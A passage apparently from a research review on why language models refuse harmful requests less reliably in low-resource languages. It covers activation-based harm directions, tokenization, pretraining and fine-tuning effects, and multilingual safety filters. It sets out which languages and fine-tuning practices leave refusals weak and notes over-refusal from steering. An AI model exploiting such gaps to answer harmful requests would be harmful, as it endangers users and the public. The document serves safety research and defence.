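| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Localised prompts gave similar results. All but one of the shares are below 10%, and Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models lack a universal representation of harm that covers these languages.

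This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the source of the harmless prompts varied by language. The English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of parallel text, and those in the remaining languages from other general datasets. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore also reflects how else the collections differ, such as in topic, length or the share of questions. If the harmless Twi texts were mostly statements, for instance, part of the measured "harm" in Twi would be the difference between questions and statements.

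The same problem affects the finding that literal and localised prompts give almost the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996). Both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that average shifts both results in the same way.

Oppong and colleagues also estimate that the models had only about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal to these prompts. The estimate covers only a fixed list of phrases, so it misses refusals worded differently or in another language and isn't a refusal rate. When Aziz and colleagues graded whole answers to their own prompts, Llama refused 38.6% of the harmful ones in Swahili.

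The study also includes AfriqueQwen-8B, a model with extra pretraining on African languages but no safety tuning. Native speakers found that it answered harmful questions in English, and that in Twi it repeated itself, copied the prompt and inserted Bible verses. These failures can't show that safety training transfers poorly, because the model had no safety training. Plots of its activations also show prompts in separate clusters by language, as do the plots for the safety-tuned models, so such clusters are weak evidence that safety training has failed to carry over.

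It is hard to establish that a model understood a request. For example, when asked in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral replied that it would. Oppong and colleagues write that the model clearly understands the language and the intent but doesn't refuse. However, they also annotated the same exchange as showing only a limited understanding of the prompt.

Ivanova tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B, with prompts that Google's service had translated and that she reviewed through her knowledge of related languages. The last column shows what happened when she added the English direction to the activations for every prompt:

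| Language | Separation (silhouette score) | Compliance | Compliance with English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 4.9% | not reported |
| Belarusian | 0.17 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 61.5% | not reported |
| Tajik | 0.07 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.05 | 87.9% | 41% |

Here separation and compliance are correlated, unlike in Wang and colleagues' results for Yoruba and German. Belarusian shows a similar but weaker pattern to English, perhaps partly because it is close to Russian. In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless prompts barely separate, and Ivanova concludes that directions computed from these two languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This conclusion is slightly too strong for Tajik, because the Tajik direction clearly affected refusal in Belarusian.

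Ivanova measured at a single layer, chosen because it worked for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was at a right angle to the English one, but it aligned better several layers later. The Tajik direction aligned better several layers earlier. Some of the apparent weakness may therefore come from measuring these languages at the wrong layer.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in several ways at once:

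| Study | Models | Low-resource languages (as each study defines them) | Harmless prompts | Main measure of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and others | Yoruba | One English set, translated | Separation of the two groups |
| Aziz and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | One English set, translated | How often harmful prompts outscore harmless ones |
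| Oppong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Different collections by language | Share of the English difference retained |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, Yoruba | One English set, translated | Separation of the two groups |

The results conflict most sharply for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B. Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in both languages, while Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative retained shares. The two teams looked at adjacent layers, and their different measures can't easily explain the conflict. A score above chance means that harmful prompts outscore harmless ones more than half the time. This is unlikely when the retained share is negative, because harmful prompts then score lower than harmless ones on average.

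The most likely cause is the prompts, especially the mismatched harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues also derive their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, which may help. Their design suits this question better because it uses the same prompts in every language, so differences in topic largely cancel out in comparisons between languages.

Ivanova's results are harder to explain away because she used the same kind of parallel prompts. Bashkir and Tajik have less data than most of the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, and the signal may really be weaker there. But the results also depend heavily on the choice of model and layer. On prompts from the same dataset, the separation score for Yoruba was 0.29 in Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.09 in Ivanova's test of the 14-billion-parameter version.

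A model may also fail to understand the request, which neither of the two explanations quite covers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could identify what a request asked for. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the range that all four studies mainly rely on, did so for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. They produced less harm in those languages than in English because they more often failed to carry out the request, not because they refused more. A high harmfulness score can therefore occur alongside a poor understanding of the request.

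Aziz and colleagues are probably right that small models often hold more information about harm than their refusals suggest, at least in languages such as Swahili and Khmer. But their title is too strong as a general rule. In languages that a model barely knows, the harm signal seems to weaken, which leaves recalibration with less to use. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how larger commercial models fail.

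### Other ways to strengthen refusal

The simplest repair is to push every prompt along the harmfulness direction, without a classifier. In the invented example, adding 2.25 to every score would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 1.25. The repair works only if harmful prompts already score higher than harmless ones. A rise in refusals alone doesn't show that they do, because a strong enough push will make a model refuse anything. Ivanova reports no refusal rates for harmless prompts, so her results for Bashkir and Tajik have this limitation.

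Kompella and Mahajan took harmful and harmless prompts in the five Indian languages that Sarvam-30B had answered, and applied the same push toward refusal at every step as the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. Because the push was the same, the harmful prompts must already have been closer to triggering a refusal. A push of the same size in a random direction made the model refuse only about 13% of the harmful prompts.

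They also found that the parts of the network most sensitive to harm largely overlap between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all near the output. The harm signal may be lost there, though the evidence is only correlational.

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, applied the English direction to Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The best results were for Llama-3.1-70B, where refusals of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points, but the study doesn't report how many harmless prompts that model refused. The smaller models show why this matters:

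| Model and language | Rise in refusals of harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Igala | 75 points | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Igala | 49 points | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hausa | 51 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, Igala | 81 points | 100% |

Only the two results with 6% over-refusal look like a repair. Even those may overstate the improvement, because in a manual check of 128 answers, most of the smaller models' "refusals" were statements that they weren't sure what language the user was writing in. The figures for Llama-3-8B also contain errors, since the published starting rate and rise add up to more than 100% in four of the six languages. In Arabic, the method mostly reduced refusals, so a developer can't assume that the English direction will help in every language.

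Other methods change a small part of the model's weights. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for chains of connected neurons that are active when a model refuses. Models already tended to be safer in languages whose chains overlapped more with the English ones. Training only these connections, under 1% of the parameters, cut Gemma-2-9B's rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. With ordinary DPO preference training, the rates were 23.8% in Bengali and 13.3% in Swahili.

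In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to detect harm using the model's middle layers, where a request and its translations have similar representations. They then train the model to take the classifier's output into account when it answers. All the training data was in English, Chinese and Korean. On MultiJail, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers in Swahili fell from 56% to 13%, while six standard training methods using the same three languages left it between 44% and 57%. On a second, translated test, the rate fell from 86% to 25%.

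This result suggests that safety training can work in a language with no safety data of its own, if the model understands the language well enough. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier detected harm in Swahili more accurately in Qwen models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili, although the gains were smaller among models that already scored well. The curve they fitted has three adjustable parameters and only one data point per model, so its exact shape means little. The overall trend is still plausible, and it implies that a method like this will help least in the languages the model saw least in pretraining.

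## How training leaves some languages weakly protected

A model may miss the harm in a request or detect it too weakly to refuse, and both failures come from its training. Researchers have proposed four causes: the way tokenizers split text, the shortage of pretraining text, safety examples that are mostly in English, and later tuning that teaches a finished model a new language. All four could contribute. Controlled experiments show that later tuning can weaken refusals, but the evidence for tokenization and pretraining is mostly correlational.

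### Tokenization

Before a model processes any text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The developer usually builds this vocabulary from a sample of text, by repeatedly merging the characters or fragments that most often occur side by side. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay in pieces. Tokenizer fertility measures the fragmentation:

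fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

As *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) explains, the minimum is 1, which means that the vocabulary contains every word in the text.

*Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) reports that Llama 3 processes the English word "illegal" as one token but splits अवैध, the equivalent word in Newari, a language of Nepal, into four: अ, व, ै and ध. With OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 1.22 tokens per word in English, a median of 2.29 in African languages, and 10.87 in N'Ko, a written standard for the Manding languages of West Africa.

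A model may plausibly recognise danger less reliably in a word split into four fragments than in one familiar word. Shah and colleagues suggest this explains the sycophancy they measured, and Oppong and colleagues list fragmentation as a possible confounder in their comparison of activations. But a correlation between fertility and unsafe answers can't show that fragmentation causes them. A language with little text online gets few tokenizer merges, little pretraining and few safety examples, so fertility and unsafe answers would rise together even if fragmentation did no harm.

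Tests of knowledge have the same problem. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fertility with accuracy on exam questions in 16 African languages, using ten models and five subjects. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and 12 of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate fertility from the amount of training data. Their results also suggest that fragmentation may not be decisive. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 differently from the same base model, with the same tokenizer and therefore the same fertility. The gap between English and the African languages was 34.4 points for V3 and 22.9 for R1, a third smaller.

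High fertility can also come from a tokenizer's rules rather than a shortage of text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an English-Nepali tokenizer that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Its developers raised the share of Nepali in the sample twice, but the number didn't change. The cause was a rule that treated a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classifies the vowel signs of the Devanagari script as marks, so the rule cut each word at every vowel sign before any merging began. Newari uses the same script, but a rule like this can't fully explain the split of अवैध, because one of the breaks falls between two letters.

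*IndicSafe* tried to rule out tokenization as a cause of the safety gaps it found. It ran 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenizers, found no unknown characters in any of 12 languages, and concluded that script coverage wasn't the cause. This test reveals little about fragmentation, because a tokenizer can represent every character and still split every word into pieces. The study also didn't test the tokenizers of the models whose safety it measured.

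The best causal evidence that tokenization affects how well a model learns a language comes from Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 small language models with 54 tokenizers, keeping everything else the same in the main comparison, and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. Models predicted every language less well when it was left out of the tokenizer's sample, and the choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52).

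When Meister and colleagues gave low-resource languages a larger share of the text sample used to train the tokenizer, however, prediction in those languages got worse on average. It worsened most in Tamil, which received the largest share. The researchers suspect that the models saw too little text in these languages to learn the extra tokens. These experiments did not measure refusals. A direct test would give identical safety training to pairs of models that differ only in their tokenizer, then compare how often they refuse.

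### Pretraining coverage

The claim that the problem starts in pretraining comes largely from *The Language Barrier*. Its researchers took Llama 2 (7B) before any safety training, along with English conversations that contrast harmful and harmless answers. They machine-translated these into other languages and trained the model on a balanced mixture. The test languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French on one side, and Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu on the other. This table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful:

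| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF on translated data | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model rarely refused in any language, so there was almost no gap between languages. Safety training helped far more in the high-resource languages, which created the gap. Since the translated data was balanced across languages, the researchers argue that the limit must come from pretraining, because a model that can barely process Hausa can't learn much from Hausa refusals.

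Balancing the data equalises its quantity but not its quality, which weakens that argument. The small translation model probably made more mistakes in Kamba than in French, and poor translations could produce the same pattern.

The same study tested coverage more directly by repeating the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, at 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource ones. The gap therefore stayed at 13.2 points, whereas the extra text should have narrowed it if a shortage of text were the bottleneck.

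The rates also exclude irrelevant answers, which made up most of the total. After SFT on the translated data, only 28% of answers in low-resource languages were relevant, compared with 38% in high-resource languages. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 20% of all answers in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with about 22% in high-resource ones. So relevant answers were more often harmful in low-resource languages, but the overall rate of harmful answers was about the same in both groups.

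Lemofouet and colleagues cite this study when they report that pretraining coverage is the main bottleneck. Ivanova's tests fit that claim, since compliance was higher in the languages with less data. But those languages also differ in other ways. Aziz and colleagues found usable information about harm in several low-resource languages where models still failed to refuse, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of text in a language such as Hausa, then give them all the same safety training.

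### English-heavy refusal and preference data

In *The Language Barrier*, the reward model used for RLHF ranked the preferred answer higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, about the 50% expected from guessing. This helps explain why RLHF barely reduced harm in low-resource languages. The reward model may have been too weak in them, or translation may have blurred the difference between the answers. Either way, adding translated pairs isn't enough to fix preference training, and developers first need to check the reward model's accuracy in each language.

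Safety examples in English can still protect other languages. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tuned two models on 2,000 English safety examples and nothing else. They then measured the share of unsafe answers to the MultiJail prompts:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
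| English | 10.2% | 0.6% | 21.9% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 37.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 33.4% | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The English examples made Llama safer in every language. In Qwen, they nearly eliminated unsafe answers in English but did nothing for Bengali, Telugu or Swahili, so the gap between English and Swahili grew from 51 points to 74. This is fairly good causal evidence that English-only safety training can widen the gap but doesn't have to. The experiment doesn't explain why more protection carries over to other languages in Llama than in Qwen.

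The size of the Swahili problem is very uncertain because the two judges disagree about it. The figures in the table use Gemma 3 27B as the judge. A second judge, Qwen3Guard, gave similar figures for Korean but rated only 14.7% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, and 27.2% of Qwen's.

### Teaching an existing model a new language

Few groups can afford to train a model from scratch in their own language. They usually take a model that already has safety training and tune it on text or instructions in the language. Upadhayay and Behzadan tuned Llama 3 on 52,000 general instructions, machine-translated into Newari. The tuned model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 100 harmful prompts in Newari and 32 of 100 in English. When a tenth of the training data was translations between the two languages, it gave unsafe answers to 49 in Newari and 44 in English.

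These numbers are worrying, but they don't show how much tuning on Newari data changed the model's safety, because the study gives no results from before tuning. The original model couldn't write Newari, so it had little safety behaviour to lose in that language. The English figure could reflect a real loss of safety, but earlier research found that tuning on harmless English data can also weaken refusals. Without a comparison model tuned on the same instructions in English, the study can't show whether using Newari made a difference.

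Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, include both comparisons. They tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, either in English or in one of eight translations, and tested them on 440 harmful prompts. For the three smallest models, compliance with the English prompts was:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on English | Tuned on Portuguese | Tuned on Hindi |
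|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Tuning on harmless English data more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests, so most of the damage to that model did not come from training in a new language. Llama's compliance rose by 4 points after English tuning and by 15 to 16 points after Portuguese or Hindi tuning, so the language did matter for that model. Qwen became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless prompts, so it was probably getting worse overall.

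Testing only in English can miss the damage. A larger model, Gemma-3-4B, generally complied with fewer harmful English prompts after tuning in another language. But after tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't reliably predict these changes, so a developer can't assume a model is still safe because it still scores well.

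When a model is tuned in one language, the loss of safety in that language is clearest if the language is better-resourced. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, Hawkins and colleagues found that compliance rose more in languages with more data. Shin and Hwang tuned separate copies of their two models on 70,000 to 80,000 general instructions in each language. Unsafe answers in Korean, a class 4 language, rose from 37.8% to 57.9% for Llama and from 10.7% to 44.6% for Qwen. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, they rose by only 0.5 to 7 points. A much higher learning rate could explain Llama's larger change in Korean, but Qwen was tuned at the same rate in Korean, Bengali and Telugu. One explanation is that a model has less safety to lose in a language where it rarely refused before tuning.

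If a community collects text in its own language and a developer uses it only to teach a model that language, the model may become more fluent but less safe. Tuning can weaken refusals, including those in English, which many of the same users also speak. Harm can also increase when refusals don't change. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, produces nonsense for 50 and gives harmful help for 20. If tuning makes the model more fluent, so that it produces nonsense for only 10 and still refuses 30, it will give harmful help for 60.

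It is uncertain how likely this is. The experiments used question-and-answer data, most of it machine-translated in the two studies that focus on this risk, whereas community corpora often consist of stories, news or recorded speech. The African-language model AfriqueQwen-8B doesn't settle the question either, because it had no safety tuning to lose. Lemofouet and colleagues still warn against adapting models to African languages without recalibrating their safety. A project that pays for a corpus should also budget for harmful test prompts in the language, and run them before and after tuning.

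### Keeping refusals during adaptation

The simplest countermeasure is replay, which means mixing safety examples into the new training data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several methods from continual learning, a field that studies how to train a model on new tasks without erasing old ones. The best was dark experience replay. Before tuning, the developer stores some harmful prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Training then minimises

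loss = error on the new data + λ × average of ‖new scores − stored scores‖²

where λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. The stored scores carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record how strongly the model preferred that text to the alternatives. This method preserved safety better than ordinary tuning in three models, but the new tasks were maths, sentiment classification and coding. None of them taught a model a low-resource language. Replaying English refusals while a model learns Hausa might well protect its English refusals and do little for Hausa.

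Another approach protects the model's internal representation of refusal. In Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, the original weights stay fixed and training learns small edits to the activations. The method first identifies a few directions linked to refusal, then adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the edit and h′ the same activation after it, while P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty doesn't apply to changes in other directions, so the model can still learn the new task. Attack success stayed close to that of the original models, but only on English tests. The method can only preserve refusal directions, so if harmful prompts in a low-resource language produce little activation along them, it won't make the model refuse those prompts.

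Layer swapping is the only one of these repairs with tests in low-resource languages. Shin and Hwang start with two copies of a model, one tuned on the target language and the other on the 2,000 English safety examples. They measure how much each layer changed in each copy:

relative change = ‖new weights − original weights‖ ÷ ‖original weights‖

They then convert these changes into shares that add up to 1 within each copy. If a layer accounts for a clearly larger share of the change in the safety copy, the merged model takes that layer from the safety copy. If its share is clearly larger in the language copy, it comes from there. When the shares are nearly equal, the method averages the two versions. The merging needs no further training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates of unsafe answers were:

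| Language | Original | Language data only | Language and safety data mixed | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% | 57.9% | 37.1% | 12.8% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 50.0% | 32.7% | 31.2% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 49.3% | 42.2% | 32.6% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 58.5% | 42.6% | 48.8% |

Swapping made the model safer than the original in all four languages, and its scores on general tests stayed close to those of the language-tuned copies. In Swahili, the mixed training (a simple form of replay) did better than swapping, so a developer should try both. English safety tuning alone made the model even safer in every language, but it doesn't teach the model the target language.

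The results for Qwen3-8B are less encouraging. Swapping reduced unsafe answers in Korean from 44.6% in the language-tuned copy to 6.4%, but every method left the rate in Swahili at 73% or higher, no better than the original model. The Swahili rates were only 27% to 32% when measured with Qwen3Guard, but they showed no improvement either.

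## Filters that screen requests and answers

An organisation that can't change how a model behaves, such as a charity or government agency using a commercial chatbot, can still add a filter, which doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. But the filter also has to work in the user's language, and most filters were trained on English examples or translations of them.

### How a filter decides

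Some filters give a single label. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) turns a chat model into a filter whose output must begin with "safe" or "unsafe". The filter in *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives several labels. It reads a request, with or without the answer, labels each as harmful or harmless, lists the kinds of harm, and records whether the answer is a refusal.

Behind the label there is usually a score, which the system compares with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless speech. Three measures describe the trade-off:

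precision = harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged

recall = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a filter gives these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 110 | 45% | 90% | 60% |
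| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60% | 71% |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5, but a service for children might reasonably choose 0.3. F1 also depends on how common harm is. If only 1% of requests were harmful, the same filter at 0.5 would catch 80 of 100 harmful requests and block 440 of 9,900 harmless ones. About 85% of the blocked requests would be harmless, and F1 would fall to 26%. A high F1 on a test full of harmful prompts therefore doesn't mean a filter will rarely block ordinary users.

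Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC or AUPRC. AUC is the chance that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC averages precision across levels of recall, and guessing gives roughly the share of harmful items in the test. Both can be high in a language where all the filter's scores are too low for a threshold chosen in English. The same problem affects some models' refusals.

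### One classifier for many languages

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, ranging from English and Chinese to Czech, Hindi and Thai. Few safety researchers would call any of them low-resource. PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples include 1.47 million machine translations from an English safety dataset and 430,000 real conversations between people and chatbots.

On 29,000 translated examples from the same English dataset, PolyGuard's larger version had an F1 of 87% for harmful requests, 74% for harmful answers and 84% for refusals. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 68% on requests and 66% on answers. PolyGuard's lead was smaller on some outside tests. Its F1 was 94% in English and 86% in the other languages on MultiJail, but 72% and 35% on XSafety. Every filter in the comparison did badly on XSafety outside English, so the test's labels may be part of the cause. When prompts mixed several languages,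 PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94% to 89%.

Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of the filter on each kind of data alone. The version trained only on translations scored 85% on their own translated test, compared with 65% for the one trained only on real conversations. On eight outside collections of unsafe text, the version trained on real conversations had slightly better recall (82% against 80%). A filter that does well on translated prompts may therefore have partly learned what translated prompts look like.

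### Translating into English first

The second design translates each text into English and passes it to a classifier that works in English. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested 27 combinations of translators and classifiers on human-written, human-labelled comments in 17 languages. The best translating system did better than the best classifier applied to the original text in 13 of 16 languages when the latter had not been trained on similar data, but in only 3 of 7 when it had.

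| Language | Direct classifier, other training data | Direct classifier, similar training data | Translation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | none | 0.67 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Amharic | none | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | none | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | none | 0.45 |

These are AUC scores, so both systems did worse than guessing in Telugu and Malayalam. They also did worse than guessing in Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada and Tamil. Four of translation's 13 wins come from these six languages, and they don't justify using either system. The five Indian languages share a dataset, so its labels may be wrong. If the labels were reversed, for example, those four wins would become losses. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where both systems beat guessing, which is good evidence for the design in languages such as Ukrainian and Turkish.

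The result of 0.99 for Amharic, which has the least web text of the 17 languages, would be very encouraging for low-resource languages if it holds, but it needs to be explained before anyone relies on it. The translator was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored close to chance on primary-school science questions in Amharic in the *Uhura* tests.

With the classifiers held fixed, the advantage of translation grew with translation quality and with the amount of text available in the language. Translation models can refuse to translate abusive text. Extra training on translation examples largely stopped Llama from refusing, but it improved detection mainly in better-resourced languages. These tests covered only toxic comments, not politely worded harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

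### Classifiers built for one region

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a filter for Singapore's government mostly on comments from local forums. Singaporeans often write in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. The 26,207 training texts consist of 20,333 local forum comments, 2,098 comments that a model rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,776 English texts from public datasets. Three language models, chosen because they agreed best with six human annotators, labelled the texts.

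The filter uses an existing OpenAI model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small classifier then scores the embedding for six kinds of harm and gives an overall verdict. Retraining the classifier takes under two minutes. The filter's F1 was 88% on Singlish and 67% on Tamil, where Google's and Meta's filters reached 73%. Its scores for Malay and Chinese were 78% and 88%, but the published tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language.

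Most of this performance came from local data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80%, compared with 45% for public English datasets alone and 82% for the two combined.

SEALGuard covers Southeast Asian languages, but the prompts used to train and test it aren't specific to the region. Shan and Yang took English prompts from existing datasets and used Google Translate to translate them into nine languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. They trained the filter on 14,800 of the resulting prompts and tested it on 266,444 others. It reached 99% precision, 97% recall and an F1 of 98%.

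That score is probably too high. Most of the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so the filter could partly learn to tell the collections apart. The same translator also produced both the training and test prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 59% of the ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, while OpenAI's filter caught 60% in English and 29% in the others. However, *PL-Guard* (2025) lists only eight languages that Llama Guard supports, and they include only one of SEALGuard's nine, Thai.

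| System | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 1.91 million examples, 77% translated | Translated prompts, 17 languages | F1 87% |
| Translation first | Existing toxicity datasets | Human comments, 17 languages | AUC 0.44 to 0.99 |
| LionGuard 2 | 26,207 texts, mostly local comments | Singapore texts, 4 languages | F1 67% to 88% |
| SEALGuard | 14,800 prompts, mostly translated | Translated prompts, 10 languages | F1 98% |

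The results can't rank the designs because each comes from a different test.

### Why translation helps one filter and harms another

Tan and colleagues also tried adding Malay and Tamil training data that GPT-4o-mini had translated from Singlish. F1 on one Tamil test fell from 51% with Singlish data alone to 23%, and it also fell on two other Tamil tests. Training on translated Tamil alone was worse still. This does not necessarily contradict Bell and colleagues, who used translation at a different step.

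Bell and colleagues translated the text that the filter had to judge, using classifiers that had never trained on translations, while Tan and colleagues translated the filter's training examples. Translation errors have different effects in the two cases. Suppose a translator softens 30 of 100 abusive comments until they are harmless. If this happens when the filter is in use, the filter may miss those 30 comments, but the classifier is unchanged. If it happens in the training data, the 30 comments are still labelled "harmful", so the filter learns to treat harmless sentences as harmful. Tan and colleagues suspect that their translator removed toxicity in this way.

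The direction of translation also matters. Bell and colleagues translated into English, which language models generally write better than Tamil. Tan and colleagues translated out of Singlish, whose slang is hard to translate for people unfamiliar with Singapore.

Translated training data clearly helped PolyGuard, which covers languages with better translation systems. Annotators rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average and almost always gave a translation the same safety label as its original. Removing the worst translations did not reliably improve the filter.

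### CultureGuard's attempt to improve translated data

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, try to make translated data more local and remove examples whose meaning has changed. The team, from the chip company NVIDIA, starts with an English safety dataset and applies four steps:

1. A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones. A question about robbing a house is general, while a request for a joke about Jews is cultural.
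2. Another model adapts the cultural examples, still in English. For India, it turns the joke into one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then vote on whether the new version is harmful, and the example stays only if the result matches the original label.
3. Google Translate puts the examples into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai.
4. The system translates each example back into English and discards it if an English filter labels the two English versions differently. A model also scores the translations and removes the worst.

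The label check in the last step would catch the MultiJail error that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up, because the back-translation would look harmless. It would miss a wrong translation that is still harmful. It would also discard a good translation if the error occurred in the back-translation.

The team added some of these parts one at a time and averaged F1 over eight tests. The first row is an earlier English-trained filter:

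| Version | Average F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| English training data | 64.2% | |
| Translated data | 81.7% | 17.5 points |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8% | 1.1 points |
| With generated jailbreak prompts | 83.1% | 0.3 points |
| With quality filtering | 84.2% | 1.1 points |

Most of the improvement came from having data in several languages at all. The paper says the plain translated version was also filtered, so it is unclear exactly what the last row adds. PolyGuard averaged 83.1% on the same tests, about one point below the final version.

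The one-point gain from cultural adaptation is small, but these tests may understate its value because many of their prompts are translated from English. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms can miss culture-specific harms. Replacing one insulted group with another, for example, can't reveal a kind of harm that isn't on the list.

### Harm as local people define it

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Native speakers in seven Southeast Asian countries chose 1,338 cultural topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in English and their own language. A second set of prompts starts from things one shouldn't do in each country and asks a model to encourage them, explain how to do them, or present them as good advice.

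Four annotators labelled each item in the second set, and items without a clear majority were marked "sensitive". Criticising Thailand's royal family, for example, is legal, unlike insulting it, but some Thais consider it inappropriate. Existing filters can't give this third label, so the benchmark counts sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful.

Across the filters and language models tested, AUPRC for requests was 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, later compared more filters on the same requests:

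| Filter | Prompts by native speakers: English | Same: local languages | Requests to break local norms: English | Same: local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen) | 98.6 | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
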